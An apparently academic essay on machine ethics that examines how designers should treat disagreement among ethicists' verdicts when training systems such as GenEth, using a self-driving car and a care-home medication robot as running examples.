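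A model of an individual can also learn that person's mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Ethicists may be more careful, but a designer would have to ask them the same questions again to find out.

Most of these methods also need many judges. The annotators in the jury learning dataset rated an average of about 31 comments each, only slightly more than the 28 questions that each ethicist answered in the Ethical Turing Test. But the program could use the answers of more than 17,000 other annotators to fill gaps in its information about one annotator, whereas the Andersons' panel had five members.

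A small project could instead have GenEth learn a separate principle from each ethicist's verdicts and let the principles vote on new cases. The designer could trace every vote to an ethicist and the cases she judged, and a split vote would be a sign that the case may be disputed. Some splits would be misleading, because GenEth's principles apply far beyond the cases they were learned from, and two ethicists who agree about a new case might still have principles that give different verdicts on it. The votes could also form a cycle when the machine has three or more actions to choose from, so the designer would need a rule for breaking cycles.

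## What each policy assumes about moral disagreement

Ethicist A thinks that a car should take control from a driver who keeps weaving out of his lane on an empty road, and Ethicist C thinks it should not. Suppose they have the same information, have heard each other's arguments, and still disagree. A designer can count, penalize, store or delete their verdicts without deciding whether one of them has made a mistake, but a policy that makes sense if one of them has may not make sense if neither has.

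### What the split might show

Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, can conclude that A or C is wrong. Other philosophers cite lasting disagreement as evidence against realism. Singh calls it one of realism's major challenges, because people expect experts to tend towards consensus and moral philosophers have not. Enoch, in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, considers several versions of the argument and concludes that disagreement itself has almost no weight against realism. Disagreement could still show that people's moral beliefs are unreliable, even if moral facts exist. A realist designer should therefore worry more about whether any ethicist knows the right answer to the weaving driver's case than about whether there is one.

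This assumes that a verdict is a belief. If so, A and C have incompatible beliefs, like two people who disagree about whether the Earth is more than four thousand years old (*Moral Disagreement*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Philosophers such as Charles Stevenson and Simon Blackburn instead describe moral disagreement as a clash of attitudes. On their view, A could still criticize C's attitude, for instance if it depends on a false belief about how often weaving drivers crash, but C's verdict would not be false in the way a wrong measurement is.

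There are at least four other possibilities:

- The case may lack a detail. A may have pictured a drowsy driver and C a playful one. This is what Anderson and Anderson look for when two apparently identical cases have opposite verdicts.
- There may be no determinate answer, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Russ Shafer-Landau argued in the 1990s that someone who believes in objective moral facts can accept this for some cases.
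- Both actions may be permissible. Peter Winch came close to this view in 1965, when he discussed Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, in which a captain has a sailor hanged although he thinks him morally innocent. Winch thought that he could not have done the same, but he did not conclude that the captain was wrong.
- Each verdict may be right relative to a standpoint. Gilbert Harman argued in 1975 that judgments about what someone ought to do make sense only in relation to an agreement among people. A and C may belong to groups with different agreements.

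When two ethicists give contradictory verdicts on a case, the correct entry in the case base depends on why they disagree. If one ethicist is mistaken, the designer should enter the other's verdict. If the case description is missing a detail, the designer needs two cases instead of one. If rightness is relative, the designer should label each verdict with its standpoint. If there is no determinate answer, the designer should enter nothing.

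GenEth records which action is *preferable*, so if both actions are permissible and equally good, both ethicists have overstated their views. The correct entry is a tie, but GenEth can't learn a tie from a verdict because its principle must not cover the negative case.

### Consensus as evidence, legitimacy or caution

The Andersons reject the claim that all value judgments are relative to societies or individuals, and point out that ethicists agree about many particular cases. This agreement is weaker evidence against relativism than it seems, since a relativist would also expect people with similar standpoints to agree. If a designer treats consensus as evidence of truth, it also matters how the ethicists came to agree.

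Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates this with an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Almost all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between what is true by definition and what is true because of how the world is). Most of those who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen didn't believe this was an accident. Kelly argues that a student who holds a view because her teacher does adds no evidence to the teacher's opinion. Even if neither influenced the other, two people who are certain to respond to a case in the same way provide only one piece of evidence between them.

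Five independent ethicists who are each right 80 percent of the time are almost certainly right when they all agree, as the earlier calculation for a 5–0 vote showed. But if all five repeated what the same teacher told them, and the teacher is also right 80 percent of the time, the probability that they are right is only 80 percent. If the two cases were equally likely before the vote, the probability is about 85 percent, so a moderate suspicion of a shared source removes most of the benefit of asking five people.

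Consensus might instead make a machine's behavior legitimate, because people can accept a policy that all sides endorse. Independence then matters less, and who agrees matters more. Suppose the five ethicists rarely drive and all underestimate how unpleasant it is to lose control of a car. Their agreement would be poor evidence that the policy is right, and drivers could object that nobody asked them. If drivers had also agreed, the policy might be legitimate even if it was wrong.

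A designer can also require consensus out of caution, to avoid building a machine on a guess. This motive is compatible with any view of moral disagreement. But the requirement excludes a mistaken verdict only if at least one ethicist disagrees with it. If all five ethicists share a bias, none of them dissents, and the designer admits the case.

### What the other policies need

**Withdrawing or revising a verdict** makes sense only if at least one of the conflicting verdicts is wrong or unusable. GenEth's rule against opposite verdicts on ethically identical cases assumes that both verdicts come from the same standpoint. If A and C judge by the agreements of different countries, both could be right. A designer who sells the car only in A's country can still remove C's verdict, which is no use there. If there is no determinate answer, both verdicts are unusable, and keeping either would teach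 the learner a determinate answer where none exists.

**Tolerating error** requires the stronger assumption that the dissenters are wrong, because the learner treats the verdicts it violates as noise. Realism alone doesn't guarantee this. It implies that A or C is mistaken, but the principle may fit the mistaken side's verdicts. If both actions are permissible, the policy can still work well in practice, because the car does nothing wrong whichever verdict the learner follows. But the dissent is then not really noise, and the designer would learn nothing from it about the ethicists' reliability.

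A designer could justify penalties without calling anyone mistaken by describing the learned principle as a compromise that overrides as few verdicts as possible. That is a claim about fairness rather than accuracy, and it would be hard to defend if one ethicist had entered 50 verdicts and another only five, since the first would have ten times the influence.

**Keeping an inconsistent record** assumes the least about moral disagreement. A designer can keep both A's and C's verdicts because she thinks one is right but doesn't know which, just as a historian can keep two conflicting eyewitness reports without thinking the event happened both ways.

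Canavotto's rule may then permit either action, which could mean that both are morally acceptable or only that the precedents don't settle the question. The car may behave the same way in either case, but the designer should treat the two cases differently. Looking for accident statistics or asking more ethicists is worthwhile if the precedents don't settle the question, but there is nothing more to find out if both actions are acceptable.

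**Combining votes** shifts these questions to the design of the vote, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines considerations such as safety and autonomy into an evaluation of an action, from *social aggregation*, which combines different people's judgments. Designers who use social aggregation must still decide whom to include, how to represent and weigh their opinions, and which procedure to use. Each of these is a moral choice that can be hard to see in a system that learns from pooled judgments.

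Baum and Slavkovik also discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called liberalism, under which individuals have the final word on some matters. For example, someone who considers nudity wrong may want her own phone to block images of it, whatever most people think. The weaving driver could claim similar authority over his own car on an empty road. If C thinks the car should leave him alone for this reason, she would object to putting the question to a panel of ethicists, even if the panel voted her way.

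| Policy | What it needs | What it also suits | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as evidence | A right answer, and ethicists who reach it independently | Cases in which dissent is a sign of error | The ethicists share a bias |
| Consensus, as legitimacy | Agreement among the people whose acceptance matters | Relative rightness, or several permissible answers | The panel leaves out people with a claim to be heard |
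| Consensus, as caution | Less harm from omitting a case than from guessing | Any view of disagreement | The principle decides the omitted case anyway |
| Withdrawal or revision | At least one verdict that is wrong or unusable | A missing detail, which the review may reveal | Each verdict is right from its own standpoint, and the car serves both groups |
| Tolerance of error | Dissent that is error | Several permissible answers, where either choice will do | The dissent is correct, or right from another standpoint |
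| Inconsistent record | Only that neither verdict is known to be useless | One unknown right answer, or several permissible ones | A missing detail would have resolved the conflict |
| Vote, to find the truth | A right answer, and independent judges who are usually right | Cases in which ethicists make occasional slips | The majority shares a mistake |
| Vote, as a fair compromise | A reason to give these judges a say | Relative rightness, or no determinate answer | The decision belongs to someone else |

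### What an outvoted ethicist should believe

If three more ethicists judge the weaving driver and all side with A, C is alone against four colleagues. Whether she should change her mind is a question about *peer disagreement*, which is disagreement between people who have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it.

Conciliatory views require an expert who disagrees with her colleagues to move towards their opinion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) starts from the fact that people don't always respond to their evidence in the best way, and argues that disagreement with other competent people often requires someone to be much less confident. The strictest version, which Kelly calls the Equal Weight View, gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. This is easy to accept in simple cases. If two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse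 race and see different winners, neither should stay sure of what she saw.

Adam Elga defends the Equal Weight View by asking what would happen if people favored their own opinions. Suppose C and A disagree about 20 cases, and each time C is 70 percent confident that she is right. She should then expect that she was right in about 14 of them and conclude that she is the better judge. But she has learned only that A disagrees with her, which can't be evidence that A is worse. A designer would make the same mistake by training a system on one ethicist's verdicts and counting every colleague's departure from them as an error.

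How far C should move depends on how she combines the opinions. If each of the five ethicists is 80 percent confident in her own verdict, taking a simple average raises C's confidence that the car should take control from 20 to 68 percent. Treating the verdicts as independent evidence from judges who are each right 80 percent of the time raises it to about 98 percent. Elga accepts that a large number of independent peers should overwhelm one's own opinion.

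Kelly objects that the Equal Weight View ignores the quality of people's reasons. If one person has judged the evidence well and another badly, the view requires both to revise their conclusions equally. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original reasons and what other people have concluded. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and sees one colleague after another reject it. She should become less certain, even though the proof is sound. But the proof is still strong evidence, and one colleague's failure to appreciate it doesn't cancel it.

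This makes Kelly more steadfast than Elga, but he doesn't think C can ignore her colleagues. He once doubted that peers' opinions should matter to someone who already had all their evidence, but he later changed his mind. On his later view, someone who disagrees with all her peers should become less confident, and if enough independent peers disagree with her, their opinions will outweigh her original reasons. With only four colleagues, C may reasonably stay more confident than the average if her argument about autonomy really is better than theirs.

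Good and bad reasoning can feel the same to the person doing it, so A and C may be equally sure of themselves. The Total Evidence View doesn't help an outsider tell whose confidence is justified. A designer would have to assess their arguments, the task she hoped to leave to the ethicists.

It is also unclear how far these arguments apply to ethics. In a later article, Christensen set aside the debate about moral realism and considered only questions that are agreed to be factual. If rightness is relative to a group's agreement, and C's group has a different agreement from A's, A's verdict gives C no reason to think she has misjudged her own group's agreement.

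Elga raises a different problem. A person can count someone as a peer on a question only if, setting aside her own reasoning about it, she thinks the other is as likely as she is to be right. Two friends can do this for a multiplication problem. But if they disagree about abortion, they probably also disagree about souls, rights and when to withhold treatment from the dying, so each already thinks the other unreliable on such matters. If C is a deontologist and her four colleagues are consequentialists, she may not regard them as peers on questions of autonomy. Under the Equal Weight View, she could then keep her opinion, but she would have to take their dissent much more seriously if they were deontologists too.

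Sarah McGrath takes a stricter view. As Sherman describes her position in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, people have no reason to think they are less likely to be wrong about controversial moral questions than those who disagree with them, so their beliefs about these questions are not knowledge. If she is right and the weaving driver is a controversial case, the four ethicists in the majority don't know that the car should take control, even though they outvoted C. This supports leaving the case out rather than treating C's verdict as noise.

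King (2011) replies in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that the key premise of McGrath's argument lacks adequate support and is probably false. Sherman offers marriage equality and gender equality as counterexamples, arguing that their supporters are now in a position to reject McGrath's view on these issues. The examples also count against a strict consensus rule, because a designer who excluded every case on which people disagree would have to exclude cases about the equal treatment of women wherever enough people opposed it.

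Even if C should change her mind, she should not change her entry in the case base. If the ethicists discuss the case before recording their verdicts and C defers to her colleagues, the designer sees a 5–0 vote instead of 4–1. The 5–0 vote looks like stronger evidence, but C's new verdict only repeats what the others thought. Ethicists should therefore record their own verdicts before any discussion. If C later finds an error in her reasoning, the designer can store her revised verdict next to the original.

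Designers may disagree about these theories too. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that a fully conciliatory view can give incoherent advice in disputes about disagreement itself, because it can require its supporters to move away from it. He recommends giving ground on many questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. A design team could similarly settle its policy for handling dissent in advance and not reopen it whenever a member objects.

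### Machines that act under moral uncertainty

In 2017, Kyle Bogosian argued that earlier projects had failed to deal satisfactorily with disagreement between moral theories, and that designers should instead make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Such a machine can act without first finding the correct theory.

One way to build it is to give each theory a *credence*, which is the probability that the theory is correct. If V(a) is the value that a theory assigns to action a, the machine chooses the action with the highest

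sum over all theories of (credence in the theory × V(a))

Baum and Slavkovik give a more general formula that also covers uncertainty about the facts. For the weaving driver, suppose the machine has 60 percent credence in a theory that emphasizes safety and 40 percent in one that emphasizes autonomy. Leaving him alone has a value of 0 on both theories. Taking control has a value of 1 on the safety theory and −3 on the autonomy theory. The expected value of taking control is

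0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.6

The car therefore leaves him alone, although the more probable theory favors taking control. If taking control had a value of −1 under the autonomy theory, the total would be 0.2 and the car would take over.

Elizabeth Harman objects that moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what people ought to do. On her view, if it is wrong to take the wheel, it is wrong however confident anyone is in the safety theory. Those who think moral uncertainty should be taken into account can accept that this is true in a sense and still point out that it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which theory is correct. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) offers the fullest defense of their position.

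Sepielli (2018), in *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, considers three other worries, and all of them affect the car.

The first question is whether a moral claim can have a probability between 0 and 1. A designer can check a weather forecaster's 60 percent predictions against the weather, but she has no similar record for moral theories. She could use the share of ethicists who accept each theory as its probability, but then the machine would be taking a weighted vote, with the difficulties of choosing the voters.

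It is also unclear how to compare values across theories. The car's decision depended on whether taking control was three times as bad on one theory as it was good on the other, but neither theory contains that comparison. A theory with extreme values could also dominate the rest. If the machine had 99 percent credence in the safety theory and 1 percent in a theory that gave taking control a value of −1,000, the total would be about −9, and the car would leave the driver in control. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) proposes basing comparisons on the theories' content, including the deeper claims that justify their values. A designer could also rescale every theory's values to the same range, which limits the influence of extreme theories but assumes that the stakes are equally high on every theory.

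Another reply is to use only each theory's ranking of the actions. In the Borda count, an action scores one point for every action it beats, and the machine multiplies the points by its credence in the theory. With two actions, taking control wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But suppose the designer divides "leave him alone" into two options, one with emergency braking on standby and one with it off, and both theories prefer standby. The safety theory ranks taking control first and standby second, while the autonomy theory ranks standby first and taking control last. Standby now wins with 1.4 points (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) to 1.2 for taking control (0.6 × 2), so the car changes its decision because the designer split an option in two. Baum and Slavkovik mention a requirement meant to prevent this, that adding near-copies of an option should not affect the result, and consider it relatively uncontroversial.

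Sepielli still worries that people can be uncertain about how to act under uncertainty. In the original example, maximizing expected value leaves the driver in control, while following the most probable theory takes control from him. A machine could assign credences to these two rules as well, but it would then need a further rule for combining them. At some point the designer has to choose a rule without a further rule to guide her, and other designers may disagree with her choice.

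A case base could supply the theories if the machine treated each ethicist's separate GenEth principle as a theory that might be correct. These principles show which action is preferable but not by how much, so the machine could not calculate expected values from them and would have to use a voting method such as the Borda count.

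## Whose verdict counts as a counterexample

A robot in a care home reminds a resident to take a painkiller that would make him somewhat more comfortable. He refuses, saying he doesn't want to be any trouble. Skipping the drug won't harm him, and the robot's principle is to respect refusals like this. Ethicist E, who once worked nights in a care home, thinks the robot should notify the nurse.

An expert's verdict becomes a counterexample only if someone accepts that it shows a principle is wrong. GenEth revises its principle to fit whatever verdicts its user keeps, so in practice the user decides which verdicts count. A more careful team would first ask whether the expert is a suitable judge, who should describe the case, whether other judges have to agree, and how much support the principle has of its own.

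### Competent judges and moral experts

In a 1951 article, the philosopher John Rawls proposed testing moral principles against the verdicts of competent judges. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, credit the article with inspiring their method. Rawls's judge needs no training in ethics. She has at least average intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, knows her own prejudices, and can imagine what matters to people unlike herself. Rawls refused to define competence by a judge's opinions, because someone could then make a principle pass the test by choosing judges who already accept it.

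Even a competent judge's verdict counts only under certain conditions. She must have nothing to gain or lose from it, and she must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a chance to be heard. She must feel certain, and she can't have reached the verdict by applying a moral theory, since it would then not be an independent test of that theory. Other competent judges must also tend to agree with her. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil relies on this last condition to defend Rawls against the charge that he appeals to mere intuition.

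E might meet every condition except agreement. But a rule that excludes her for that reason would also have excluded the first people to condemn slavery. Anderson and Anderson cite slavery as an issue on which moral opinion has changed, and they want an ethical theory to allow for updates when people resolve a contentious issue. Somebody has to disagree before opinion can change, so a project meant to allow updates needs to record verdicts that don't yet have support.

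The Andersons set a higher standard for judges than Rawls did. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, by Hooker and Kim, quotes a 2011 passage in which the Andersons say that expertise comes from "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" and that ordinary people are unlikely to be the best judges of ethical dilemmas. Ethicists have more time to think about hard cases, know more of the arguments, and have more practice at finding differences between cases. According to Anderson and Anderson, long discussion of specific medical cases has led ethicists to agree about many of them.

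### The experimental challenge

Hooker and Kim (2018) object to basing machine ethics on anyone's intuitions. They argue that an intuition is not an argument, that irrelevant details influence intuitions, and that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from other people's. They add that relying on human judgment defeats the purpose of machine ethics, much as copying human drivers' errors would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car.

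Their evidence about professionals is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave as they believe they should, not about ethicists' intuitions. An ethicist can judge correctly that she should give more to charity and still not do it. The experiments on order and wording described earlier tested philosophers' verdicts directly, so they support the claim better. In those experiments, time to reflect did not reduce the order effect, which also weakens the reply that ethicists can think more carefully than drivers in traffic.

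Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, defends the use of hypothetical cases despite such errors. Scientists don't give up experiments because some go wrong, and he thinks philosophers should likewise look for ways to catch mistaken verdicts. He also reports that professional philosophers' verdicts on most thought experiments match lay people's fairly well. This suggests that philosophers' verdicts are not just a product of their training, but also weakens the case for asking ethicists rather than lay people. Ethicists' expertise may lie more in noticing relevant features and explaining how cases differ, which GenEth also requires.

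Hooker and Kim propose testing whether an agent's reasons are consistent instead of relying on intuitions. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he could no longer get away with it, so his reasons fail the test.

The result depends on how somebody describes the reasons. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver without a patient uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss. Few ambulance drivers are in that situation, so if this were his real reason, the siren would still work for him even if all of them did the same. If his reason is that he needs to be on time for something important, and every driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down and his plan would fail. Hooker and Kim require the most general description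 that is true of the driver's reasoning, and a person has to find it.

They also give their own counterexample, in which a company gives false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison because this will raise its share price. They argue that the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit to 10,000 other people, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This argument works only if the system adds up its duties, which GenEth's principles don't do. A lower bound on autonomy could rule out the false testimony however many people gained. The example is also an objection only if readers already agree that framing the manager is wrong.

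### Who describes the case

Hooker and Kim have a stronger objection to how the Andersons coded a case much like E's. A patient refuses a drug that would make him more comfortable, and the Andersons' verdict is not to notify the overseer. In Hooker and Kim's reconstruction, notifying has the values (0, 1, −2) for harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying has (0, −1, 2). The positive case is therefore (0, −2, 4), in which a gain in autonomy outweighs a loss of benefit.

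Hooker and Kim deny that notifying the overseer violates the patient's autonomy. He may prefer that the overseer not know, but notifying the overseer doesn't stop him from doing anything he planned to do. Hooker and Kim looked for a justification in the Buchanan and Brock book that the Andersons had relied on, and found only Buchanan and Brock's expert opinion.

If neither action affects autonomy, the same verdict is coded as (0, −2, 0). The preferable action no longer does better on any duty, so GenEth would reject the entry and prompt its user to change something. The same judgment about what the robot should do is therefore a useful training case under the Andersons' coding and a mistake under Hooker and Kim's.

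E's disagreement also concerns autonomy. She thinks the resident is refusing out of politeness, so notifying the nurse would hardly go against his wishes. If someone else codes his words as a firm refusal, the case base will contain her verdict but not the reason for it. The designer should let her code the case herself before anyone agrees on a common description.

### When one ethicist trains and tests the system

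In MedEthEx, the same expert enters how far each action satisfies each duty and then says which action is right. Anderson and colleagues test the resulting principle on further cases and refine it to match ethicists' intuitions. If a single ethicist does all of this, each disagreement he notices between the principle and his intuitions becomes a reason to change the principle, until no disagreements remain.

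In the Ethical Turing Test, the project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth's principles on all 28 questions. This shows that the system learned his opinions, not that they are right, because a system built from his coding and verdicts should agree with him whether his verdicts are good or bad. If he has a blind spot, it affects the coding, the verdicts and the test in the same way, so he will never find the counterexample that would reveal it.

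An outside ethicist could find errors that the system copied from the project's own ethicist, but her rate of agreement with the system needs careful interpretation. Suppose the project's ethicist is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the system copies him perfectly, so he agrees with it every time. An outsider who is also wrong in 10 percent of cases, independently of him, would agree with it only 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The lower score is more informative, but only if somebody examines each disagreement instead of assuming that the outsider is wrong. It would help to have different people code the cases, judge them and evaluate the system, with the evaluators giving their own verdicts before they see the system's.

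### The claims of patients and the public

None of these arrangements gives the resident a say. He knows better than any ethicist whether he wants the pill, and other residents could say whether they also turn down help to avoid being a nuisance. Their answers are evidence about the features of the case, and ethicists need that evidence even if they alone decide which action is right.

Residents also have a claim that doesn't depend on what they know, because the robot acts on them. They can reasonably object to a policy that nobody asked them about, even a good one. Rawls's conditions would require that a resident get a hearing but stop him from judging his own case, because he has something to gain or lose. That makes sense for settling a dispute between two people, but less sense for a decision about the resident's own body, where his consent helps determine what is right. Hooker and Kim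 give consent this role. They think that notifying the staff about missed medication does not violate a patient's autonomy if he knowingly agreed on admission that the staff would be told and might restrict his privileges.

The public has a different claim, since most citizens will never live with a particular robot but may have to share a road with self-driving cars. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, lists a project on public opinion in policy decisions that began in 2020. The Andersons earlier wanted to keep machines out of situations where ethicists disagree, but in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) suggest that citizens' preferences could break the tie when experts can't reach a consensus. They argue that this would be more democratic and make people more willing to accept the technology, partly because people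 find it hard to let an authority decide matters of life and death for them.

In their framework, experts choose the features, the public judges the cases, and inductive logic programming learns a principle from the majority's verdicts. They tried it on 16 Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a car must continue or swerve and someone dies either way. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers. In every dilemma, one side was crossing the road legally and the other illegally.

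The published codes show that the majority sided with the legal crossers all 16 times. In eight of the dilemmas, this meant sparing one person instead of two, and in four of those eight, everyone on the road was a child. The majority would therefore let the car kill two children crossing illegally in order to spare one crossing legally. Many ethicists might consider this a clear counterexample to the public's policy. But the framework has no step at which experts can overturn a majority's verdict, because their main task is to choose the features beforehand.

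The experts' choice of features also affects the result. A single lower bound on legality fits all 16 verdicts, but the principle that Awad and colleagues report also has bounds on how many men and women each action spares. It could not have included these if the experts had left gender out. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features is often debatable and biased, and suggest that citizens help make it, with experts screening the results.

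They also warn that the public can be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority can impose its interests on a minority. Their respondents were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so they recommend a nationally representative sample. Even such a sample would probably leave out young children, who have a lot at stake in how cars treat pedestrians.

Verdicts can also get lost after the public has given them. In the April 2020 preprint, Awad and colleagues present a narrower rule as a summary of the public's policy. But they derive it from a table containing the verdicts of an invented policy, which they had used to demonstrate the method. That policy gives the opposite answer in the four dilemmas where the majority spared one child over two. The resulting rule allows an action to do worse on legality by up to 3, whereas the same procedure applied to the public's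 actual verdicts would require it to do better by at least 3. Readers can find the discrepancy only because the paper prints every case.

### Whether a principle can outweigh a verdict

Even a suitable judge can be wrong, so the designer has to decide when a principle should survive a conflict with a verdict. One view is that a clear case can refute a principle outright, and the Andersons' work began with such a case. Their early program JEREMY followed hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure. The user estimated how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that effect was, as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. JEREMY multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. Anderson and colleagues thought the theory was consistent, complete and practical enough for a machine, but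 they rejected it because it could permit killing one person to save five.

A principle meant to hold in every case is false if it has one real exception. In mathematics, as Williamson notes, a single proven counterexample is decisive, but nobody can prove a moral verdict in the same way. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues that a conflict between a theory and a verdict shows only that the theory or some other assumption is false. The other assumption might be that intuitive judgments about hypothetical cases are a good guide to the truth.

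How much a contrary verdict weakens a principle depends on how reliable the verdict is and how much support the principle already had. Suppose a principle is 90 percent likely to be right about a case before anyone judges it. If a judge who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees, that probability falls to 69 percent, so the principle is still more likely to be right than the judge. If the case is so clear that judges are right 99 percent of the time, the probability falls to 8 percent.

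In *What Good are Counterexamples?*, Weatherson (2003) argues that a good theory can survive contrary intuitions. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time, and they reject the theory because of cases like this. Weatherson thinks it is possible, though perhaps not likely, that the theory is right and the intuition wrong.

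He judges theories by how well they fit people's intuitions, whether their general consequences are acceptable, whether they use theoretically important concepts, and how simple they are. A conflicting intuition counts less against a theory if it is weak, the case is far-fetched, or the theory's defenders can explain why people get it wrong. But a theory that conflicts with nearly all intuitions is false for that reason. Rawls also allowed that a principle could be kept despite some contrary verdicts, if competent judges who compare the two come to feel that the verdict was mistaken.

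E's case is realistic, since people in care homes often refuse pills. But by Weatherson's definition, a case is a counterexample only if most people share the intuition about it, so she doesn't have one yet. His defense also works better for utilitarianism, which has arguments behind it besides its fit with particular cases, than for a principle that GenEth has learned from a few verdicts. Such a principle has no other support, so there is little reason to favor it over a new verdict that conflicts with it.

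Williamson worries about theories that fit verdicts too closely, and compares them to curves fitted to measurements. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point on a graph, including the mistaken ones, but it will probably miss the next measurement, and the curve that replaces it may look quite different. Scientists therefore prefer a simpler curve that misses a few points, and mistaken measurements also stand out more against such a curve. GenEth's driving principle has 25 lower bounds for six verdicts, so a mistaken verdict may not stand out, although some of the bounds exclude nothing.

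According to Williamson, philosophers don't usually reject a theory because of one person's verdict. Others have to find the verdict convincing for themselves, much as scientists repeat an experiment. But repetition won't catch a mistake that everyone makes. *Heuristics* (Williamson 2023) describes a common rule of thumb that small changes don't matter. Suppose an ethicist thinks the car should leave a slightly drifting driver alone, then considers a series of drivers who each drift a centimeter further than the last. If she never thinks that one centimeter matters, she will end up saying that the car should leave alone a driver who is about to go into a ditch. If asked about that driver first, she would want the car to take control. No principle fits all of these verdicts, so even a correct principle would seem to have a counterexample.

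A simple principle risks failing to fit real exceptions as well as mistaken verdicts. Particularists would expect this to happen, because curve-fitting works when the measurements follow a fairly simple pattern, and they doubt that morality does.

### A lone dissenter who is right

Suppose E and four colleagues judge the case of the resident who refuses the painkiller. The four think the robot should stay silent. E disagrees and is right, because the man wants the pill and would take it if a nurse offered it.

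The designer codes the resident's words as a firm refusal. For harm, benefit and autonomy, the four colleagues' positive case is (0, −2, 2) and E's is (0, 2, −2). All five agree on two other cases. The robot should notify the nurse if a resident will come to harm without his medicine, and stay silent if the medicine would do almost nothing. These two verdicts and the four colleagues' verdict on the painkiller fit the principle that an action is preferable if it prevents more harm, or if it prevents as much and respects the resident's wishes more.

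| Policy | What happens to E's verdict | What the robot does | What remains of her dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only agreed cases | The designer excludes the case | Stays silent, because the principle still covers the case | Nothing |
| Withdraw or revise | E gives way to her colleagues and withdraws it | Stays silent | Nothing, unless the designer archives it |
| Tolerate error | Her colleagues' verdicts outweigh it | Stays silent | An entry in the list of violated verdicts |
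| Keep an inconsistent record | The system keeps it as a precedent | May do either | Her verdict and her reason |
| Combine votes | Her colleagues outvote her by 4 to 1 | Stays silent | At most, a note of 80 percent support for silence |

Asking the ethicists again gives E her best chance to persuade the others. If she explains what residents often mean when they say they don't want to be any trouble, her colleagues may change both the coding and their verdicts.

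With penalties, her verdict is unlikely to prevail. If each verdict carries a penalty of 2, a principle that matches hers incurs a total penalty of 8, and one that matches her colleagues' incurs 2. Even if both principles were equally short, her verdict would need a penalty above 8 to prevail.

If the system keeps an inconsistent record, E's verdict can affect other residents. Suppose E chose to notify the nurse for the sake of pain relief, while her colleagues chose silence because the man had refused the drug. Canavotto's rule permits either action for an identical resident, although counting precedents would favor silence. Now suppose another resident refuses the same drug but is also groaning, which is a further reason to notify the nurse. E's precedent counts against silence, and her colleagues' precedents can't support it because the man they judged was not groaning. The robot must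 therefore notify the nurse, whereas without E's precedent it could have done either.

### A record that lets the dissent return

Following the four colleagues is usually sensible. If each of the five ethicists is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, a lone dissenter is right in only about one of every 65 four-to-one splits. But if the four were only repeating the view of one teacher, who was no more reliable than E, then E would be at least as likely to be right as they are. A designer can't let every dissenter change the principle, but she can keep enough information to find the rare one who is right.

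For E's case, the designer should store:

- her original verdict, with the date and a code that identifies her
- the exact description she read and the cases she judged before it
- the features and degrees she would have entered herself
- her reason, in her own words
- whether she gave the same verdict when asked again, and what she knew about her colleagues' opinions each time
- what the project did with her verdict, who decided this and why

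The designer can then search for other verdicts given for the same reason, including withdrawn ones. She can also retrain the system with E's verdict in place of her colleagues' and list the cases where the old and new principles give different results. If the list is long or includes cases of serious harm, the dispute deserves more attention.

New judges should assess the case without seeing the earlier votes. If three of them independently agree with E and are as reliable as the first five, the split becomes 4–4 and the odds are even. That would be a good reason to suspend the principle for this type of case and let a person decide.

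E's reason also suggests a quicker test. She thinks residents who say they don't want to be any trouble often want the pill, so staff could privately ask them whether they would have liked one. A designer who had kept only the 4–1 vote would not know to ask residents this.
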